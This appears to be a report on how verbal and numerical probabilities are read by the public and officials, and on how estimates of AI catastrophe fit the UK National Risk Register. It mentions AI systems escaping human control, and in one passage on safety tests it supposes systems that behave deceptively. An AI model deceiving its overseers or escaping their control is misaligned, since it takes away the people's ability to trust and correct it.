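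Budescu blamed the low agreement on the IPCC's cut-offs, which are more extreme than ordinary usage. He advised the panel to redraw them to match what people naturally mean, remove the overlaps and always print a range. When his team rescored the British and Australian answers against ranges drawn up this way, agreement rose from 26% to about 40%, which is still low.

However, widening the range for "very unlikely" to match how the public interprets it would take away a term for small probabilities, and many estimates of AI catastrophe are that small. Wintle and colleagues suggest keeping some words for ranges as narrow as 0–5% or even 0–1%. The IPCC's 2021 report still used 0–33% for "unlikely".

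### The same test with the American table

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the US table in Directive 203. They recruited 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, and gave them eight statements from American intelligence reports. Some participants saw only the words, others saw the numerical range in brackets, and the rest could see it by clicking a link to the full table or holding the mouse over the word.

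The main measure was the overlap between a reader's range and the US range. Suppose a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15%, while the US range is 5–20%. The two ranges share the 10 points from 5% to 15%, and together they span the 19 points from 1% to 20%, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%. The table below gives the average overlap and how often a reader's single best estimate fell inside the US range.

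| What readers had | Average overlap | Best estimate in range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Mouse-over note | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The 66% is an average overlap, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of readers understood the words correctly. By the easier measure, most readers did reasonably well even without help. The American ranges don't overlap, and Wintle and colleagues think this is one reason readers did better with them than with the IPCC's.

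Fewer than half of the people with the link to the scale used it, and those who did opened it for about two statements in eight. A careful likelihood scale in the appendix of an AI report would therefore probably not help most readers. Even readers who could see the range placed their best estimate outside it 18% of the time. Some may have been careless, and others may have thought the analysts meant something other than the printed range.

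### "Unlikely" and the impression of disagreement

Wintle and colleagues also found that readers' estimates varied more for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than for "likely" and "very likely". More recent work suggests that the negative words convey more than a probability. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments on 4,150 people, which mostly compared "unlikely" with phrases such as "a small probability" and "a small possibility".

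In one experiment, 481 UK residents read that a scientist in a televised discussion had called a 3 °C rise in temperature either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". Of those who read "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist disagreed with the others, compared with 22% of those who read "a small possibility". Yet participants took the two phrases to mean similar probabilities, 24% for "unlikely" and 19% for "a small possibility". When participants had to choose a reason to complete a flood forecast, 97% of those given "unlikely" chose a reason why the flood would not happen, compared with 20% of those given "a small possibility".

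A later experiment gave 802 people one of four forecasts and told them that it came from the IPCC.

| Forecast of 3 °C of warming | Scientists thought to agree, out of 100 | Readers who focused on it happening |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" to reach it | 42 | 34% |
| "A small probability" of reaching it | 59 | 75% |
| "10–33% probability" of reaching it | 62 | 79% |
| "Likely" not to reach it | 40 | 39% |

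Kent feared in 1964 that a reader would dismiss a 30% danger described as "improbable", and these figures support his concern. Juanchich and colleagues also cite an earlier computer game in which people were less likely to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told that it had "a small probability". However, the four forecasts of warming did not produce different levels of concern. In another experiment with 873 people, "a small probability" raised concern, but its effect on perceived agreement shrank or disappeared when the forecast went beyond what participants expected.

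Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive phrases, such as "a small probability" rather than "unlikely", for low-probability outcomes that the evidence supports. Their advice is harder to apply to AI. Climate scientists largely agree on the main findings, so a word that suggests disagreement misleads the reader. Experts' estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe differ by factors of hundreds, and an official who heard "a small probability" might wrongly infer that most experts accept the estimate. Neither phrase is neutral, and advisers will be drawn to "a small probability" if they think a 5% risk deserves preparation and to "unlikely" if they think ministers should set it aside.

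### Severity changes the words

In 2001, Patt and Schrag tested whether people choose and interpret verbal probabilities differently when more is at stake. They divided 152 science students at Boston University into four groups. Two groups played weather forecasters who knew that an event had a 10% chance and had to pick one of the IPCC's seven terms for it. The event was a devastating hurricane for one group and early snow flurries for the other. The other two groups played television viewers who heard that the hurricane or the snow was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and picked a numerical range for its probability.

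The forecasters tended to use stronger words for the hurricane than for the snow. "Unlikely" was the most common choice for both events, but more forecasters called the hurricane "likely" or gave it a "medium likelihood". Viewers took the same words to mean a lower probability when the words described the hurricane. Their most common answer was 1–10% for the hurricane and 10–33% for the snow.

In ordinary conversation the two habits may cancel out, since speakers exaggerate serious dangers and listeners discount what they hear. A fixed likelihood scale stops the speaker from exaggerating, but the listener may still discount. Patt and Schrag give the example of a hurricane that would do $10 million of damage. At a 10% chance, the expected loss is $1 million. If the public takes the forecast to mean 5%, it will prepare for a loss of $500,000. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite this work when they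 warn authors that readers may interpret likelihood terms differently depending on the size of the consequences.

The experiment was small, with fewer than 40 students in each group, and Patt and Schrag didn't pair speakers with listeners to see whether the two errors cancel. They also describe an earlier study with similar results, in which people estimated what a doctor meant by phrases such as "slight chance". When participants knew that the conditions were equally common, their estimates rose with severity but fell again for life-threatening illnesses. If that pattern holds for the most extreme events, officials would discount an AI catastrophe more heavily than an ordinary AI accident described in the same words. None of these researchers tested an event close to that size.

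### One AI claim in three forms

Nearly all of the subjects in these experiments were members of the public, many of them students or volunteers, and none of the researchers set out to recruit officials. Civil servants may read more carefully or have staff who know the table. Wintle and colleagues found that people who were better with numbers agreed more with the US scale, but the link was modest. Other researchers have tested security officials, negotiators and legislators directly. For now, suppose that officials read as the public does, and that a panel of advisers using the IPCC's scale agrees on a 2–10% chance of a particular catastrophe. It could write any of these sentences:

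> It is very unlikely that an AI-enabled attack or accident will kill more than a million people before 2040.

> There is a 2–10% chance that an AI-enabled attack or accident will kill more than a million people before 2040.

> It is very unlikely (2–10%) that an AI-enabled attack or accident will kill more than a million people before 2040.

Readers of the first sentence would disagree widely about the probability it meant. Many would put it well above 10%, as the Illinois volunteers did, although the scale of the deaths might lead others to choose a lower number. Whatever their number, most would probably think first of reasons why the attack or accident won't happen, so a minister could guess 25% and still treat the matter as closed.

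The second sentence requires no translation, and it would probably direct readers' attention to the possibility that the event happens, as "10–33%" did for warming. It could also make the advisers seem more united than they are. Context can also affect how people interpret numbers. Patt and Schrag describe a study in which people heard that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching malaria. They used more certain language, and later remembered a higher number, when the destination was Calcutta than when it was Honolulu. An official who already worries about AI might likewise remember "2–10%" as something higher.

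The third sentence has the best record for conveying the intended probability. It should bring most estimates closer to the advisers' range, but perhaps not inside it, since the Illinois volunteers who saw numbers still put "very unlikely" at 17%. The word "unlikely" may also still suggest that the event can be ignored. Changing the opening to "There is a small probability (2–10%)" might solve that problem, but Juanchich and colleagues tested phrases and numbers separately, so their results don't show how readers would respond to the two together.

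## How security officials, negotiators and legislators handle probabilities

Researchers have tested how officials, including colonels, diplomats, climate negotiators and members of parliament, handle probabilities. None of these studies included an estimate of AI risk, so any lessons for AI briefings must be inferred from other subjects.

Officials can misread an adviser's probability or make a poor judgement of their own, and the two errors are easy to confuse. Printing the number would help an officer who reads "remote chance" as 30%, but better wording from an adviser won't correct an officer who is 90% sure of something false.

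### Misreading the adviser

In a well-known test, about two dozen NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports turned probability words into numbers. They agreed about some words but disagreed widely about others, so their experience apparently hadn't given them a shared vocabulary. Mauboussin and Mauboussin (2018) credit the test to Kent in *If You Say Something Is “Likely,” How Likely Do People Think It Is?* They got similar results when they surveyed a larger group from outside the intelligence and scientific communities.

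Readers may also consistently interpret terms as meaning lower probabilities than their writers intended. *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025) cites an early study by Wark, which suggested that readers of intelligence gave its terms lower numbers than the analysts who wrote them. In 1951, the State Department chairman likewise took "serious possibility" to mean a lower probability than its writers did.

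Before the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but their written report told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount that the report's author, Brigadier General David Gray, said he had expected readers to understand this as "not too good". Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. If the report had given the 30% figure, he would at least have known that his military chiefs expected the plan to fail.

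Dhami and colleagues tested how 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets interpreted the official probability terms. Each participant saw a chart of 12 people linked to an insurgent group, with a term such as "likely" written on each link. Without a list of definitions, they marked the probability that each person belonged to the group. Seven of the terms came from the British yardstick and one, "roughly even chance", from the American table.

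| Term | Middle of the official range | Median Dutch reading |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 2.5% | 30% |
| Highly unlikely | 15% | 10% |
| Unlikely | 30% | 30% |
| Realistic possibility | 45% | 60% |
| Roughly even chance | 50% | 50% |
| Likely | 65% | 70% |
| Highly likely | 85% | 85% |
| Almost certain | 97.5% | 95% |

Most of the medians are close to the official meaning, but two are far off. The typical participant thought a "realistic possibility" was more likely than not, although British analysts use the phrase only for chances below 50%. Participants misjudged "remote chance" even more. It is the lowest term on the British yardstick, but its Dutch median was three times that of "highly unlikely", and individual answers ranged from 5% to 65%.

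The participants were reading in a second language, which may explain some of this. But British and Canadian analysts also overestimated "remote chance" in a study by Ho and colleagues, which Dhami and colleagues cite. If a British note to NATO allies called an AI catastrophe a "remote chance", meaning 1%, some readers might take it to mean nearly one in three.

The Dutch participants also judged charts that showed probability by the darkness or thickness of the lines, without words. The charts conveyed the intended probability no better than words did, and about a fifth of participants took a darker line to mean a lower chance.

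### Whether numbers encourage officials to take risks

In 1976, analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency worried that percentages would make guesswork look precise. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) was the first study to test how percentages affect officials' decisions. It tested for three possible harms: numbers might make officials readier to act, push them further in whichever direction the evidence pointed, or make them less willing to wait for more information.

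In their first experiment, 208 students at the US National War College read three invented stories about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. Most were military officers, typically lieutenant colonels, colonels or their naval equivalents, and the rest included diplomats and intelligence staff. Each story had an optimistic, a neutral and a pessimistic version. Some participants read the probabilities as words and others as percentages. All of them then rated, from one to seven, their support for the proposed action and for waiting for more information.

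In the neutral version of the rescue story, analysts thought it "likely" (or 65%) that three American aid workers were in a compound in Syria. If they were there, Special Forces were "very likely" (80%) to bring them out alive. There was an "even chance" (50%) that American soldiers would be hurt or killed. Friedman and colleagues gave this story alone to 199 students at a second military college, Air University, and all three stories to 1,458 members of the public online.

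| Who took part | Stories | Change in support for acting when numbers replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| National War College | All | −0.10 (could easily be chance) |
| National War College | Neutral hostage rescue | −0.92 |
| Air University | Neutral hostage rescue | −0.81 |
| Public, online | All | −0.45 |

Numbers did not consistently make any group more willing to act. They also did not amplify the effect of the evidence, since percentages did not raise support for the optimistic plans. Officials who saw percentages were more willing to wait. At Air University, average support for delay rose from 3.1 to 4.1.

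Friedman and colleagues conclude that numerical probabilities make decision makers less willing to support risky actions, but their evidence from officials is narrower. Of the nine story versions tested at the War College, only the neutral hostage rescue showed a clear effect, and it was the only version they tried at Air University. Officials in both groups reacted similarly to it, so the effect is probably real for that story. For the other stories, the conclusion rests on the public's answers.

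Numerical estimates may have led to more caution because they are easier to combine than words. If there is a 65% chance that the hostages are there and an 80% chance of saving them if they are, the plan has a 52% chance of success. A plan whose two steps are "likely" and "very likely" to work can therefore have only about an even chance of success. Friedman and colleagues don't know whether the extra caution came from more careful thought or from a reluctance to base decisions on numbers.

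The direction of any effect on AI policy is hard to predict. In the hostage story, the raid was the gamble and waiting was the cautious choice. A minister might see either letting companies build more powerful systems or imposing strict new controls as the gamble. If percentages make officials warier of the proposals they are attached to, attaching one to the controls could weaken support for them. In addition, the lowest probability in the neutral rescue story was 35%, far above most estimates of AI catastrophe.

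### Officials as judges of probability

In the second experiment, the same War College students made their own estimates on 35 questions about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014, using either percentages or one of seven probability words. Friedman and colleagues converted both sets of answers to a common scale and scored them by the squared gap between estimate and outcome, so a lower score is better.

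Officials who used percentages scored 14% worse than those who used words because their answers were further from 50%. Their answers were 26 points away on average (equivalent to 76% or 24%), compared with 19 points for those who used words. The gap depends partly on how one converts words into numbers, and two other conversions reduced it to 6% and 8%. It also came mostly from the officials with the weakest judgment. Among the better half, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

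Percentages can help officials but can also tempt less skilled advisers to overstate their case. Friedman and colleagues still lean towards using numbers because training can reduce overconfidence.

Friedman then ran a much larger survey for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), collecting 63,130 judgements from 1,894 officials between 2015 and 2023. The officials came from more than 40 NATO allies and partners and were studying at military colleges in the United States, Canada and Norway and at the NATO Defense College. About three-quarters were military and the rest civilian. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for instance that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most statements concerned current facts, so Friedman could give people their results straight away.

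| Probability the officials gave | Share of those statements that were true | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 22 |
| 80% | 55% | 25 |
| 90% | 57% | 33 |
| 95% | 62% | 33 |

When officials answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All 19 groups were overconfident, civilians and soldiers alike. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting study that identified the superforecasters, did better. Events they called 95% likely happened about 85% of the time.

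Overconfidence worsens a squared-gap score, where lower is better. An official who says 90% about statements that are true 57% of the time averages 0.35, while one who says 60% averages 0.25. Answering "50%" to every question also scores exactly 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68% did worse than they would have by always answering 50%. Officials gave higher probabilities to statements that were more often true, but they exaggerated the differences. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have improved their scores by being less certain about every answer.

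He found the same pattern when officials expressed probabilities in words. When they called a statement "almost certain", it was false 32% of the time. They were also more overconfident about future events than about current facts, although this may be because the forecasting questions were harder.

### Reversed questions and two minutes of training

The officials were also too ready to believe whatever they were asked about. For 280 questions, Friedman wrote two opposite versions and gave each official one at random. Some estimated the chance that the terrorist group ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others the chance that Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. The two average answers should add up to 100% or slightly less, but they added up to 110%. The sum was above 100% for 244 of the 280 questions.

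If this holds for AI, an official asked "What is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2050?" may put the risk higher than one asked for the chance that it doesn't. An adviser could ask both questions and point out when the two answers don't add up to 100%. Friedman recommends estimating the chances of several possible outcomes together instead of testing one claim, as Friedman and Zeckhauser did for intelligence reports.

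A warning that took two minutes on average reduced officials' overconfidence. Friedman showed 689 randomly chosen officials a chart of earlier groups' mistakes and told them that nearly everyone would have done better with less certainty. They scored 0.274 (lower is better), compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who didn't see the warning, and 91% of the improvement came from greater caution. The warned group still did worse than if they had answered "50%" every time, though the warning closed about two-fifths of that gap. Friedman measured the effect in the same sitting, so it may have worn off within days. The colleges liked the exercise enough to add it to their core courses, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials*.

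These were quick survey answers, which Friedman says measure intuition. Officials working on a real decision can look things up, consult colleagues and take their time. Friedman cites a study by Mandel and Barnes of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government intelligence unit, which found the analysts underconfident overall. Studies of American analysts have had mixed results. Careful procedures may therefore correct much of the problem, but ministers often form views in meetings without such procedures.

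Friedman advises officials to treat something they think is likely as having a chance closer to 60% than 90%, and something they think is unlikely as closer to 40% than 10%. He recommends the same correction for advice from others. This makes sense for the mixture of ordinary questions in his survey, but not for rare disasters. A minister told that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% shouldn't move that estimate towards 40%. Statements that officials rated at 10% were true 32% of the time partly because of which statements the survey contained. A survey about events as rare as human extinction would have produced a very different figure.

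### Negotiators who keep their own view

Officials can also understand a forecast and still give it little weight. *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* (Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, 2017) reports this from in-person interviews with 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at COP21, the 2015 climate conference in Paris. More than half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegation.

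Bosetti and colleagues first asked participants for the probability that the world would warm by less than 2 °C by 2100, by 2–3 °C, by 3–4 °C or by more than 4 °C. These ranges cover every possibility, so the answers should add up to 100%, but only 18% of participants gave answers that did. Bosetti and colleagues rescaled the rest to total 100%. For example, answers of 20%, 50%, 40% and 20% add up to 130%, and dividing each by 1.3 gives about 15%, 38%, 31% and 15%. After rescaling, the median probability of warming below 2 °C was only 8%, although the conference agreed to aim for well below 2 °C.

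Next, the participants saw a chart of climate models' forecasts for one path of future emissions and gave their probabilities again, this time assuming that path. About 19% copied the forecasts almost exactly, 61% moved towards them, and 18% didn't change their answers. On average, the new answers were closer to their earlier ones than to the forecasts. The researchers put the same questions to 140 European business students, who started from similar beliefs but moved further towards the forecasts.

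Holding on to an earlier view can be reasonable. Bosetti and colleagues note that someone who knows of disputes about the models could reasonably trust them less. But the active negotiators stayed further from the forecasts than the other policymakers did, perhaps because their answers reflected their countries' negotiating positions. A minister who has already told parliament that AI is safe, or that it threatens humanity, may likewise respond to a new estimate in line with that position.

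Each participant saw one of three versions of the chart. The simplest showed the average forecast and the range covering 90% of the models, the second added dots for the models outside that range, and the third showed a dot for every model. Policymakers who saw every model generally gave answers closer to the forecasts, except for warming above 4 °C. The business students responded about equally to all three versions, so a test on students alone would have missed the benefit.

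An AI briefing could similarly show each expert's estimate as a dot, so officials could see whether a few extreme answers were pulling up the average. However, climate models rest on physics and past measurements, and officials might have less reason to be persuaded by a collection of expert opinions.

### Legislators and simple calculations

Members of parliament have to vote on risks even if they are uncomfortable with probability. The Royal Statistical Society's *New RSS survey tests statistical skills of MPs* reports on a test of 101 British MPs in the winter of 2021–22, which asked for the probability of getting two heads from two coin tosses. The answer is 25% (50% of 50%), and 52% of the MPs got it right. Another 32% said 50%, which is the chance of getting heads on one toss.

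In 2011, 40% of MPs had answered the same question correctly. Masters warns in *Behind the numbers*, a commentary for the Royal Statistical Society, that with samples this small the true change could be anything from a fall of one point to a rise of 24. MPs did about twice as well as the public. A quarter of the 2,001 adults surveyed for the society's *Heads or tails* (2022) gave the right answer.

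The coin question and the hostage rescue both require multiplying two probabilities. Many arguments about AI catastrophe also require multiplying probabilities. If a disaster requires three things to go wrong, and each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three is 12.5%. An MP who answered 50% for the coins might remember the 50% from such an argument and miss how much lower the combined chance is.

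Far more of the MPs got a harder question wrong. It asked them to imagine a test for a virus that wrongly gives a positive result to one in 1,000 people who don't have it, and to say how likely they were to have the virus if they tested positive. Only 16% correctly said there was not enough information to know.

The missing information is how common the virus is and what share of infected people the test catches. If the test catches all of them and one person in 1,000 is infected, then among 100,000 people it finds the 100 infected people and wrongly flags about 100 others, so a positive result means about a 50% chance of infection. If one person in ten is infected, there are 10,000 true positives and 90 false ones, and the chance is about 99%.

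An official could meet the same problem with AI safety tests. Suppose a company says that its test for deceptive behaviour wrongly flags only one honest system in 1,000. The chance that a flagged system is deceptive also depends on how common deceptive systems are, which may be unknown, but a minister might take the company's figure to mean that a flagged system is almost certainly deceptive.

### The odds before the bin Laden raid

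In the spring of 2011, American intelligence officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser later reported that estimates of the probability that he was there ran from 30% or 40% up to 95%. President Obama said he found the discussion confusing, even misleading. According to the journalist Mark Bowden, Obama told his advisers that the odds were fifty-fifty.

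Obama's advisers gave him numbers, so he had to decide what to do with several different estimates, not work out what they meant. He had some reason to distrust the highest, because in Friedman's survey the statements that officials rated at 95% were true only 62% of the time. But calling the odds "fifty-fifty" discarded most of what his advisers knew. If four advisers had said 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%, their average would have been about 69%.

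The difference in estimates didn't change Obama's decision, because he ordered the raid while believing the odds were even. It would have mattered if he had thought the raid was worth the danger only when the probability was above 60%. Bin Laden was there, but one case can't show whether the adviser who said 95% was better calibrated than the others.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range of estimates can always be reduced to a single probability without losing anything relevant to an immediate choice. They would use statements of confidence to tell the decision maker how much that probability might change if analysts gathered more information. Obama needed to know this because he could either send the team at once or keep watching the suspected bin Laden compound and risk a leak.

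The same advice is harder to follow for AI. The highest estimate of bin Laden's presence was about three times the lowest, and the raid settled the question within weeks. Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are much further apart, so a combined figure depends more on the averaging method. Falling back on "fifty-fifty" would also do more damage. If the most worried expert had said 10%, a minister who answered "fifty-fifty" to mean that nobody knows would be giving a probability five times as high.

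## The UK National Risk Register and the problem of very small probabilities

The lowest estimate in the bin Laden debate was 30%, but governments also plan for disasters with a chance of 1% or less. The UK compares such disasters in its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. The latest edition, published in July 2026, covers 95 risks, including pandemics, floods and attacks on the power grid.

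### How the government scores a disaster

Officials begin by writing a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Officials then estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years. For malicious acts such as terrorism, they use two years because those threats change faster.

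They also judge the harm on seven dimensions, such as human welfare, essential services and the economy. Likelihood and impact each get a score from 1 to 5. The scale for deaths and costs below comes from the previous edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025).

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
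| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Each likelihood band is about five times as high as the one below it. The UK government explains that the top band starts at only 25% because all the risks in the assessment are fairly unlikely. Officials plot each risk's likelihood and impact scores on a grid, the risk matrix, so that readers can compare a heatwave with a chemical attack. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

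The matrix distinguishes small probabilities more finely than the intelligence tables do, since it splits everything below 5% into three bands. But a chance of 1 in 600 and a chance of one in a billion both get the lowest likelihood score, 1. An accident that kills 1,001 people gets the highest score for deaths, the same as an event that kills everyone in Britain.

### Why AI has no score

AI has no likelihood score in the register because the UK government classes it as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, as climate change does. Only acute risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response, get scores. AI affects some of those scores indirectly, for example by making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch.

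The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, explains the separate treatment by calling probabilistic assessment "less effective" for systemic and enduring risks. It instead uses a research review, workshops on possible futures and a map of how 26 chronic risks affect one another. Its entry on AI discusses biased decisions, lost jobs, disinformation, crime and the design of bioweapons. The entry gives no probabilities and does not mention loss of control or human extinction.

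The reason is good for job losses and bias, which have no single event to assign a probability to. It is weaker for a system escaping its developer's control or an attack planned with AI, because either could happen on a particular day and require an emergency response. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, criticised the 2023 edition for leaving AI out of the acute risks.

Experts are also willing to estimate probabilities for AI risks over the register's five-year period. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)* reports that a panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if present trends continue. A 10% chance would score 4 for likelihood in the register. However, "catastrophic" meant either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so the result doesn't show how many of the 18 the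 panel expected to be deadly.

In February 2026, an MP asked in a parliamentary question whether the next edition of the National Risk Register would include scenarios in which humans lose control of AI. The security minister, Dan Jarvis (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that a separate AI risk register, kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, includes them. A week later a technology minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described the possibility of losing control as "taken seriously by many experts". Neither minister gave a likelihood. The guide to the July edition still lists AI as a chronic risk.

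A second obstacle is that officials need evidence for a scenario. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published an internal rule for the classified assessment. The rule requires a worst case to be "challenging yet plausible" and to rest on material such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. Human extinction has no precedent. The rule keeps out speculation, but it also favours disasters that resemble past ones. Until 2023 the register's worst-case pandemic was influenza, but the pandemic that arrived in 2020 was caused by a coronavirus.

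### The 65,000 deaths of 2009

Before 2009, the UK's plans allowed for a flu pandemic that would kill up to 750,000 people. Based on the pandemics of the twentieth century, planners assumed that at most 50% of the population of 60 million would fall ill and at most 2.5% of those would die.

If each rate had a one in ten chance of being that high, and the two were independent, the chance of both being that high would be one in 100. A planning document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) says that combining the rates "can be misleading", but keeps 750,000 as the national planning figure. The figure also leaves out the effect of medicines, hospital care and hygiene. Another document, from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), says that significantly more serious pandemics are possible.

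Swine flu reached the UK in April 2009, and the first reports from Mexico were alarming but unreliable. By 6 July the UK had recorded ten deaths. On 16 July England's chief medical officer, Sir Liam Donaldson, announced a new reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths, which assumed that up to 30% of the UK's population of about 62 million would fall ill and up to 0.35% of those would die.

Dame Deirdre Hine, who led the official review of the response, wrote in *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (2010) that headlines had reported the worst case of 65,000 deaths in "somewhat alarmist terms". By March 2010 the virus had killed 457 people in the UK, about one for every 140 deaths in the worst case.

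That gap doesn't prove that 65,000 was a poor planning figure, because a worst case should nearly always be higher than the outcome. But newspaper readers who saw "65,000 deaths" couldn't tell whether the chance was one in five or one in 500, so they could easily mistake a planning limit for a forecast.

Hine judged the response "proportionate and effective", although critics accused the government of overreacting. The response cost £1.2 billion, according to Williams (2010), and more than half went on vaccine contracts and stockpiles agreed in anticipation of a pandemic. Hine found that ministers had expected too much of early modelling, and wrote that "modellers are not court astrologers". She also described a tendency, when information is scarce, to assume the worst case and pay for it. Some contributors told her that it had been hard to switch from a plan for a severe pandemic to a plan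 for a mild one. She recommended that ministers decide deliberately between funding the worst case and planning for the most likely outcome while watching for changes. She also wanted experts to review how planners calculate their scenarios.

Hine's second approach would be harder to apply to AI. Flu produces weekly counts of cases and deaths, so the modellers of 2009 could become extremely accurate once better data arrived. If an AI system escaped human control, there might be no mild early phase in which to measure the danger and change course.

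### Five AI estimates on three scales

Suppose officials decided to score human extinction from AI anyway. Published estimates for AI catastrophe include 0.1%, 0.38%, 3%, 12% and 25%. The middle three come from a 2022 forecasting tournament, and the 12% was for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, not extinction. To compare the scales, the table treats all five as the chance of the same event by 2100. The register takes its phrases from the UK intelligence yardstick but widens "highly unlikely" from 10–20% to 5–25%.

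| Estimate | Register score | Register phrase | US intelligence phrase | Narrowest IPCC term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | Remote chance | None | Exceptionally unlikely |
| 0.38% | 2 | Remote chance | None | Exceptionally unlikely |
| 3% | 3 | Remote chance | Almost no chance | Extremely unlikely |
| 12% | 4 | Highly unlikely | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| 25% | 4 | Highly unlikely or unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

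The two lowest estimates fall below 1%, the bottom of the US table. An analyst who described 0.38% as "almost no chance" would be suggesting a probability of at least 1%, nearly three times the actual estimate. On the register's scale, the four lowest estimates get different numbers but the same label, "remote chance", which covers both 0.1% and 3%, a 30-fold difference. On the IPCC's scale, "unlikely" would correctly describe all five.

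A 3% chance of losing all of the UK's 69 million people amounts to about two million deaths on average, although the American phrase for it, "almost no chance", sounds like a reason to do nothing. If a programme could remove a tenth of that risk, which is again a guess, it would prevent about 207,000 deaths on average. At £2 million per death prevented, the finance ministry from the earlier example would pay up to about £400 billion for it. If the risk were 0.1%, for which there is no American phrase, the ministry would still pay up to about £14 billion on the same guess. By comparison, Defence Online (2026) reports commitments of about £1 billion to health protection against pandemics and £1.83 billion to a network of biosecurity centres.

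The scores in the table are also too high, because the estimates run to 2100 and the register looks five years ahead. There are about 15 five-year periods between now and 2100. If the risk were the same in each, a 3% chance overall would mean a 97% chance of getting through all 15 and about a 99.8% chance of getting through each one, so the five-year risk would be about 0.2%. By the same method, 25% becomes 1.9%, 12% becomes 0.85%, 0.38% becomes 0.025% and 0.1% becomes 0.007%. The 12% estimate would fall from a score of 4 to 2, and the lowest two would both score 1.

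Few people who give high estimates think the risk is spread so evenly. Many expect the danger soon after companies build very powerful systems. If the whole 12% were spread evenly over the next ten years, the chance in the first five would be about 6%, which again scores 4. An official therefore can't place an estimate on the register without asking when the adviser expects the danger.

### Odds, comparisons and finer bands

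An adviser could replace the phrases with odds, so that 0.38% becomes "about 1 in 250". This avoids a decimal that a hurried reader might misread as 38%. But with odds a larger number means a smaller risk, so someone comparing 1 in 250 with 1 in 33 can mistake the first for the larger risk. Expressing every estimate out of 1,000 solves this, and the five become 1, 4, 30, 120 and 250 in 1,000.

Stating a probability as odds can also change decisions. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked psychiatrists and psychologists whether to discharge a patient from a mental hospital. Of those told that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, 41% refused to discharge the patient. Of those told that the patient had a 20% chance of doing so, 21% refused. The likely reason is that "20 of every 100" makes people picture the violent patients. An adviser could therefore raise or lower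 a minister's concern by changing only the form of the estimate, and should probably give both forms. Odds such as "1 in 250" also sound like a count of past cases.

Comparison with familiar risks has better support. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman described chemical plants whose chance of a fatal accident ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million. People who saw only the odds rated the plants as about equally risky. They could tell the risks apart when they also read detailed descriptions of other accidents, such as car crashes, with different probabilities. The participants were not officials, and most AI estimates are much higher. But a minister may find it just as hard to feel the difference between 0.1% and 0.38%.

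Choosing a fair comparison is difficult. About 1,600 people die on Britain's roads each year, which gives a typical resident roughly a 0.2% chance of dying this way over 75 years. An adviser could truthfully say that 0.38% is about twice that, but a minister might then conclude that AI is about as acceptable as driving, although a road accident doesn't kill everyone at once. A pandemic is a closer match. Even the 25% estimate for AI, spread evenly to 2100, implies a smaller chance over five years than the 5–25% that the government gives its worst-case pandemic. But extinction would kill about 90 times as many people in the UK as the old flu scenario of 750,000 deaths.

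The government could also add bands below 0.2%, such as 0.04–0.2% and 0.008–0.04%. Numerical bands avoid the problem with Kent's 11 phrases because nobody has to find a word for each band. But officials would have to judge whether a risk was 0.1% or 0.01%. They can use records to do that for some floods and industrial accidents. They have no such records for AI, so they would probably be guessing which band to choose.

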